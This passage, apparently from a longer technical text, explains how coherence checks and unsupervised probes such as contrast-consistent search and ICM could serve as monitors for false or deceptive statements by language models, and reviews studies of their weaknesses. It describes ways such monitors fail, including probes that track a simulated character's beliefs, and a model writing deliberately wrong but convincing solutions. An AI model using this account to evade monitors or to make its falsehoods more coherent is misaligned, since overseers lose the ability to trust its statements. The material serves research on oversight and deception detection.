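The mathematician Bruno de Finetti described a test for coherence in 1937. Each stated probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, so a ticket for a claim at 90% costs 90 cents. A bettor may buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices. By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities are incoherent if and only if some combination of bets, called a Dutch book, makes money whatever turns out to be true.

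With the incoherent drug confidences, the bettor sells one ticket on each claim and collects $2.30. At most two tickets can pay out, so the bettor keeps at least 30 cents. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, which here is 10 cents per dollar, or 0.1.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) emphasises that a set of stated probabilities allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, if and only if it breaks the laws of probability. A search for Dutch books therefore catches every way in which a given set of answers breaks those laws, while a checker that tests only a few chosen rules can miss a conflict. The search requires information about how the claims are logically related, but not about which are true.

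A computer can find the best Dutch book with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The checker first lists every outcome that the logical relations allow. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false, let pᵢ be the stated probability, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets bought (negative for tickets sold). The arbitrage profit is

L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

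The inner minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. Without the limit on the total stake, a bettor with any Dutch book could make this profit as large as they liked.

The same number also measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast:

L = min over π of [ max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ| ]

Here π is a probability distribution over the outcomes, and qᵢ is the probability it gives claim i. The two agree because of the minimax theorem. If an opponent chooses π to minimize the bettor's average profit, the result is the same whichever of them chooses first. When the opponent goes first, the bettor's best reply is to stake everything on the claim with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, so the opponent chooses π to make the largest gap as small as possible. In the drug example, the nearest coherent forecast is 80%, 70% and 50%, which is 10 points away on each claim. Dragonevskiy (2026),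 in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work.

Correct probabilities are coherent, so an arbitrage profit of 0.1 proves that at least one stated probability is wrong by 10 points or more. Like any contradiction, the profit doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this measure on forecasts of stock returns. In an unusually incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would fall between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's recent standard deviation), 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

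A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, it also falls in one of the narrow ones, so the bettor's winnings cover the debt. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 either way. The model had answered 14 questions, but the best Dutch book used only these three, so the solution also shows a reviewer which answers are inconsistent.

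The researchers drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 "stock-days". They gave the models 60 days of past returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. The ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session. They tested 15 models, including several from 2026, and sent 365,100 queries, most of them to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

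GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, about a hundred times as high. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. These scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score.

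Logical links between questions made the forecasts less coherent. Adding events to a set can never lower its arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets in which several joint events added up to a single event had higher profits than sets without that link.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. The researchers added one of seven remarks to the questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. Incoherence rose most, about tenfold, when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Suggesting 70% may raise the model's probabilities for both an event and its opposite, so that they add up to more than 100%. Coherence also fell when the prompt included a useful piece of information, a news headline about the company.

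Asking about all 14 events in one query removed almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the questions got the same answer all five times.

### What a monitor sees in separate sessions

Users question a deployed model in separate sessions, so a monitor should do the same. If the monitor put all its questions in one prompt, the model could adjust its probabilities to fit one another. The test would then show almost no incoherence, while users would still receive incompatible answers.

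Comparing probabilities from live traffic is harder because users supply different information. If one patient mentions kidney disease and another mentions coffee, the model can reasonably give them different probabilities that drug A is safe with drug B. The checker can remove this difference by attaching the same patient's message to every question and asking each one in a fresh session. The probabilities should then be coherent whether or not the message is relevant. For the same reason, Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role throughout each test.

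Training models to predict text may cause some of the incoherence between sessions. Dragonevskiy imagines training data from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% when a question is formal and 20% when it is informal. A bettor can then buy a ticket at 20 cents and sell one at 80 cents, for a guaranteed gain of 60 cents. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly. But developers train deployed models further after this stage, and Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that a penalty for such differences can reduce them.

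The method also requires a list of possible outcomes, which quickly becomes too long. In the stock study, one day has four possible outcomes and four days have 256. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a billion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but checking all groups up to a fixed small size remains manageable. A monitor would therefore have to divide its record into small groups of related claims.

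### Ten separate checks

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), tested ten rules separately. The researchers took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, and had a language model write related questions, such as the negation of each one. They tested forecasters built on eight models, all now old, and compared each forecaster's rule violations with its Brier score.

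They wanted a measure that would tolerate noise, since a forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next isn't badly flawed. They also imagined a bettor, but in their version the price moves as the bettor trades. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

V is 0.0001 for probabilities of 50% and 51%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%. The researchers chose 0.01 as the threshold for a failed check.

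V also gives more weight to conflicts near 0% and 100%. Suppose a model says that a drug combination is safe with probability 89% and unsafe with probability 1%. These add up to 90%, which is 10 points below 100%, while answers of 50% and 60% add up to 10 points above it. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases, but V is nearly six times as large for the drug answers. A medical monitor would probably prefer V, because the first drug answer implies an 11% risk and the second implies a 1% risk.

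The table gives the correlation between each check's average V and the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with more violations were less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
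| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
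| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy best on both sets of questions. This may be because they are harder to pass without judging how events affect each other. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

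These correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters, several of them built on the same model. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. On news questions, the correlations for the combined score and most of the individual checks are weaker than that. The results also depend on how violations are measured. On website questions, the expected-evidence check's correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.77 when the researchers instead compare each violation with the random variation expected from a coherent forecaster.

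Older models often failed the negation check, which is the simplest one. OpenAI's o1-mini failed it on 58% of the website questions. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 10 points away from 100% in 59% of cases. Newer models do better. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly, although it still made some errors with "and" and "or". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models it tested were very consistent across the outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin passing $200,000 and passing $220,000. A monitor that used only the negation check would therefore soon find few contradictions.

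### A decision model's probabilities

Decision models, the cheap judges described earlier, give a probability with each verdict. Software can act directly on these probabilities, so it matters whether they fit together. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied, whether it did not apply and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three labels was right.

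The comparison between Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, used two measures of Qwen's probabilities: the probability the network gave to "yes" as its next word, and a probability that Qwen wrote out. The table covers 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question asked whether a label applied and the other asked whether it did not.

| System | Average distance of the two probabilities' sum from 100% | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
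|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 29.3 points | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | 12.2 points | 47 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its violations were about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. The two sets of Qwen results err in opposite directions even though they come from the same network, so some of the incoherence must come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. A monitor that changed its method could mistake the resulting difference for a change in the model.

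Jev did worse when three answers had to fit together. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average, when they should have added up to 100% because exactly one label applies to each item. Li and colleagues could therefore tell that Jev tends to give "yes" too much probability without knowing the right label for any item, but they couldn't tell from this which of the 160 items Jev got wrong.

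Asking all ten questions in one request nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence but made no difference to Jev's. This may be because GPT-OSS-120B can compare the events in its written reasoning before it answers, while Jev writes nothing. A monitor that uses a decision model as its judge should ask it both whether two claims conflict and whether they are compatible. If the judge answers "yes" to both, its verdict depends on the wording.

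### Coherence as a stand-in for accuracy

Coherence would be a very useful substitute for accuracy if it were reliable, because a checker can measure it immediately. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on events that nobody can score until 2028. The correlation of 0.91 in the stock study makes the idea look promising, and part of the connection is mathematically certain. Dragonevskiy, extending a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, shows that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error whatever happens. (Here "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes.)

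Making forecasts coherent can reduce their total error while making individual forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the correct probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change reduces the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was correct, becomes 5 points too high.

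The guaranteed improvement is also tiny when the incoherence is small. For the three stock forecasts that gave a profit of 0.011, the improvement in the Brier score is about 0.0001, while the models' scores were around 0.2. For Mistral Small 3.2, it is at least 0.003, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. Incoherence can therefore explain some of the worst models' inaccuracy, but very little of the inaccuracy of models that are nearly coherent.

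Much of the correlation is probably due to stronger models being better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues compared their forecasters' Brier scores with the underlying models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for website questions and 0.38 for news questions, only a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten checks combined. The conditional check correlated considerably more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did on both sets, which suggests that it measures something more specific than general ability.

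A monitor also can't use a correlation between models to determine which of one model's answers are wrong, or whether making that model more coherent would make it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy using GPT-5.1, with web search, on 1,587 forecasting questions. Moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones removed every coherence violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself, the violations also disappeared, but the score got 4% worse. Averaging ten forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6% but left roughly half of the incoherence.

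Their best method was to train a smaller model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them, which improved the accuracy score by 9.3%. Without the penalty for incoherence in training, the forecasts were much less coherent but just as accurate. Leaving out the reasoning kept most of the gain in coherence but cut the improvement in accuracy to 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from the evidence in the reasoning. Paleka and colleagues also found no reliable gain in accuracy when they tried to enforce coherence.

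Overconfidence can make a model look coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared a Qwen model's confidence in two-step questions with its confidence in the second step alone, after it was given the answer to the first. Confidence in the whole question should never be higher. When the model assessed its own answers, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, because nearly all its reports were close to 0% or 100%. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the rate was 31%. A monitor that relied on the model's own reports would have missed most of these violations.

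Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its arbitrage violations. There is much less evidence that training for coherence improves accuracy, and a developer who rewarded coherence directly could break the correlation with accuracy that made it a useful measure. A monitor can test whether the correlation still holds by including some questions that will be settled within weeks and then checking whether the model was least accurate on the subjects where it was least coherent. The monitor should repeat this test after each update.

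## Looking for truth inside the network through consistency

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, whether a model states them or only represents them internally. If a network's activations record which sentences are true, that record should follow this rule even when the model's answers are false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used the rule to train a probe without labeling sentences as true or false, a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). If CCS worked reliably, a monitor could compare the probe's outputs with the model's statements and catch a lie that the model tells the same way every time.

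### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a list of yes-or-no questions and doesn't need the answers. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, such as "Is drug A safe with drug B? Yes" and "Is drug A safe with drug B? No". One of the two is correct. The researcher runs each text through the network and saves the activations at the last word.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No", which has nothing to do with drugs. CCS removes this difference through normalisation, which subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations and does the same for the "No" texts.

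The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of normalised activations, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

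loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence by requiring at least one output to be low. The table gives four invented pairs as examples.

| Probe's behaviour | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
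| Confident that the answer is yes | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Confident that the answer is no | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The probe answers a new question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.925 for the first pair. But the first and last rows have the same loss, so training can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the better result. They also suggested that questions joined by "and" could, in principle, show which meaning is correct.

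CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. These averages cover five models, all long obsolete.

The most encouraging result for a monitor came from a test with misleading prompts. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompts, so this evidence comes from a single model.

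### The Google DeepMind critique

A group at Google DeepMind spent a long time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector, which would measure the gap between what a model knows and what it claims. In December 2023 they reported that it didn't work. Their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023), argues that CCS finds the most prominent feature in the activations, which may not be truth.

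Their argument includes a short proof. The questions can be sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of words. If a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question in the even group, and the reverse for the odd group, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, even though the probe's answers depend only on word count. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low outputs alike, shows that someone could change any trained probe's answers to any others without changing its loss. This is possible because reversing the answer to one question doesn't change the loss, as the first and last rows of the table show, and each question contributes to the loss separately.

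The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a simple weighted sum of activations can produce them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

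In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The researchers chose her opinions at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive or negative. This doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. A model further trained to follow instructions showed the effect this clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

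Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text. The task was to identify the text's topic, and according to the prompt, Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. The probes differed only in their random starting values before training. Two standard methods that don't use consistency mostly stayed accurate.

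One of those methods is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most. On ordinary prompts, PCA and CCS gave similar answers, which suggests that the consistency rule contributes little to CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, confirmed this by removing each term of the loss in turn. On Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93% with both terms, 94% with the confidence term alone and 67% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions when the texts in each pair differ in little besides truth, but a word like "Banana" can cause more variation.

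### How confident the critics were, and the replies

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for making AI systems safe, and about 70% confident that the same was true of all methods that search for knowledge through consistency without labels. Their main reason for the second figure is that a capable model can simulate other people and AI systems. A simulated expert's beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own, so adding consistency rules may not distinguish the two.

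They also tried to show CCS finding the beliefs of people with a particular political stance, but the experiment failed, mostly producing inaccurate probes that disagreed with each other. Most of the researchers still put the chance that CCS could find other entities' beliefs at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. That is a lot of confidence after a failed test, although they had lowered it and listed several other possible causes of the failure, including a bug and a model too weak to detect the pattern.

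Burns had already argued in 2022 that even if several features inside a network resemble truth, there may be few enough for a researcher to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues answer that it is useful for a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They add in their post that it isn't obvious how anyone would recognise the model's own beliefs among these, which seems to be the main crux. They say they would change their minds if somebody showed that a network stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or found an objective way to tell whether a search had recovered the model's own knowledge.

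A reader of the post raised a more technical objection. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both a high output, which the loss penalises heavily. According to the discussion, the probe instead detects a combination of words. It gives a high output to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed", so its outputs for the two texts in a pair are always opposite. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but not this combination.

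Another reader objected that Chinchilla had only learned to imitate human writing, so it might have no beliefs of its own. One of the researchers agreed that the lack of models trained as assistants was a significant limitation, but expected simulated beliefs to be a problem in those models too.

### Two repairs

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to remove the combinations that the probe responds to. The method first averages the two sets of activations in each contrast pair. The average should contain almost no information about which answer is true, because each pair contains one true text and one false one, but it still shows whether the prompt ended in "Banana". The method then groups pairs with similar averages and normalises each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the combination of "positive" and "Banana"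 is the same as the word "positive" alone, so subtracting the group's average removes it.

The table shows the accuracy of probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with and without this step.

| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |
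| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| The same claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The first two rows show a real improvement. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice interfered with the original CCS probes less than DeepMind had reported, and they couldn't reproduce the effect with the anti-capitalist version of Alice on any of the three models they tried.

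The last two rows show a remaining problem. One prompt introduces "Professor Smith", a character described as careful and wary of myths. Introducing him made CCS 10 points more accurate, as in DeepMind's tests, and cluster normalisation didn't change that. The labelled probe scored 81% with both prompts, so the activations contained the information either way, but CCS found less of it with the plain prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't separate a model's knowledge from a character's.

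Polarity-aware CCS checks the quality of a probe and doesn't try to improve it. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair each harmful statement with a safe one that opposes it, and add "Yes" and "No" to both. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the safe statement, and q⁺ and q⁻ are its outputs for the harmful one, the contradiction index is

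CI = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

Suppose the probe outputs 0.92 for "Yes" to the safe statement and 0.14 for "Yes" to the harmful one, and 0.08 and 0.86 for "No". The index is then about 0.20. If the "Yes" outputs are instead 0.85 and 0.88, and the "No" outputs are 0.15 and 0.12, the index rises to about 0.77, because the probe accepts two opposite statements. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the output for "Yes" to one statement with the output for "No" to its opposite. It is close to zero when they match and negative when the "Yes" and "No" outputs favour different statements.

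Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. To test whether the probes responded to meaning, they replaced the word "not" with the nonsense word "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 for changing how they built the pairs. The probes were therefore responding to negation and not just to an extra word. But even in the larger models, only 28% of the layers gave a probe that separated harmful from safe statements at least 75% of the time.

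A low contradiction index also doesn't show which of two opposing statements a probe accepts. In the researchers' illustration, a probe that accepts the safe statement scores 0.17 and one that accepts the harmful statement scores 0.20. A monitor could use the index to discard incoherent probes, but a probe that tracked a character with coherent opinions would pass.

### Labels that predict one another

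Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many features satisfy simple logical rules. (Burns is one of the co-authors.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), adds a further requirement, which is that a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. It doesn't use a probe or read activations. It searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels for a list of statements, using the probabilities that a pretrained model, one with no further training as an assistant, gives to the next word. The score for a set of labels is

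U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of broken rules)

where xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. A typical rule is that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
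2. Pick another statement, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled statements.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, try the allowed combinations of labels for the two clashing statements and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

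Step 3 lets a correct new label overturn a wrong old one. Step 4 helps the search recover from a bad start, and ICM lost only some accuracy when the researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong.

The table compares models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with the same models fine-tuned on labels from people or answer keys. The CCS column shows results for the best layer and the better of the two ways to read the probe, which favors CCS.

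| Task | ICM | Provided labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Checking maths solutions (Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Llama 3.1 70B) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

ICM also worked on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

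The researchers also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. When they removed the logical rules, accuracy dropped only moderately on questions about common misconceptions, but on the choice between replies, the search almost always gave everything the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual prediction matters most and that the rules mainly prevent this uniform labeling.

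Mutual prediction doesn't obviously solve DeepMind's problem, because a model could predict Alice's opinions from one another as well as it could predict the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using a method that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate. They used political statements from a fact-checking website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. Most of the methods they tried, including CCS, sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

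Canavan and colleagues tested two other conditions a monitor would meet. In one, nearly all the training examples belonged to the same class, such as 99% safe computer commands and 1% malicious ones. In the other, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer and should get middling scores. No method reliably did well in any of the three tests. Combining several predictors and adding labelled examples of an easier task each helped only partly.

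### When coherence should lead to truth

Why ICM works as well as it does is still partly unexplained. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory based on how compactly a model could describe a whole set of answers. They define the coherence of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

χ = Σ log₂ P(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. ICM scores a set differently, by having the model predict each answer from all the others, including later ones. The most coherent set may not contain the most popular answer to any single question. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular on fries, also at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. The most coherent answer is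 therefore mayonnaise on both.

For a procedure that balances coherence against accuracy on N labelled examples, the theory guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. Suppose N is 1,000 and δ is 5%. If the pretrained model gives the full set of correct answers a probability of about one in a million, χ* is −20 and the guarantee is about 70% accuracy. If χ* is −200, the guarantee falls to about 10%, which is useless. Coherence therefore helps most when the truth is already something the pretrained model finds likely. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best practical starting point for this reason, and that it makes most conspiracy theories incoherent because they clash with so much of its training data. They leave open whether this is enough to pick out the truth.

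The theory doesn't fully cover ICM, which uses no labelled examples for the task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining has already supplied the equivalent of labels. Their main theorem also concerns a lower limit on accuracy in unusually bad cases, so it doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in typical cases.

Their experiments are small. In one, repeatedly revising answers for coherence raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Stopping each run at its best round would have given an average of 46%, so the revisions often went too far, although picking the best round afterwards exaggerates the loss. To stop at the right time, a developer needs some correct answers to compare with.

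Another experiment is closer to monitoring. The researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for "incorrect but convincing" ones, then had a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, judge them. When the tiny model judged solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. However, when the researchers took groups of about five solutions to related problems and measured how much the solutions in each group helped the model predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. A weak checker may therefore get useful evidence from comparing solutions it can't follow individually. But GPT-5 was writing wrong solutions on request, and a model that had learned to deceive might make its falsehoods fit together better.

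### Using such a probe in a monitor

A probe could give a monitor evidence that doesn't come from the model's answers. For example, after a contradiction search finds the three conflicting drug claims, the probe could suggest which one to look up first. If exactly one claim is false and the probe classifies each claim correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will single out the false claim about 73% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a random guess. The probe also takes little compute, because the network only has to process each claim twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and doesn't have to generate any text. Checking a million claims a day would take two million of these short runs, while repeated sampling would require ten million extra answers.

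The same probe would work poorly as an alarm because false alarms would far outnumber real ones, as they can with a judge that compares claims. At 90% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 honest claims a day.

Users in ordinary conversations also often state opinions, as Alice does. If a user writes "I'm sure these drugs are safe together", the probe may report that opinion just when it is needed to tell whether the model is only going along with the user. The checker can avoid this by giving the network the extracted claim on its own, but that doesn't show how the network represented the claim during the conversation.

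Another difficulty is that most of a deployed model's claims are probably true, whereas Burns and colleagues balanced their questions so that each answer was right half the time. If "Yes" were always the right answer, subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Rewriting half the claims as negations would restore the balance, but the probe might then learn to detect the word "not".

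CCS requires reading a network's activations, so only the developer or someone hosting an open-weight model can use it. An outside auditor who can only send prompts cannot. ICM needs the probabilities of possible next words and probably works best with the pretrained version of a model, which developers of closed models rarely offer.

A probe's weights apply only to one layer of one version of a network. An update can change what each activation represents, so the developer should retrain the probe, or at least test it again, after each update. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS varied a lot between layers. Schouten and Bloem found that on some datasets it also varied with the random starting weights, with a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points. They eliminated the variation from starting weights by replacing the gradual training with an equation that has an exact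 solution, and accuracy stayed about the same.

A developer testing a new probe needs claims with known answers, both to measure its accuracy and to establish which end of its scale means "true". The developer should then add irrelevant words and other people's opinions to the prompts and check that the verdicts don't change. Having these labelled claims gives the developer less reason to train without labels. Probes trained on correct answers beat CCS in nearly all of these comparisons, and Farquhar and colleagues call labelled training a good place to start in ordinary cases. Unlabelled methods are most useful on questions that nobody can answer, but nobody can test a probe directly on those questions.

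## Comparing answers given with and without a reason to deceive

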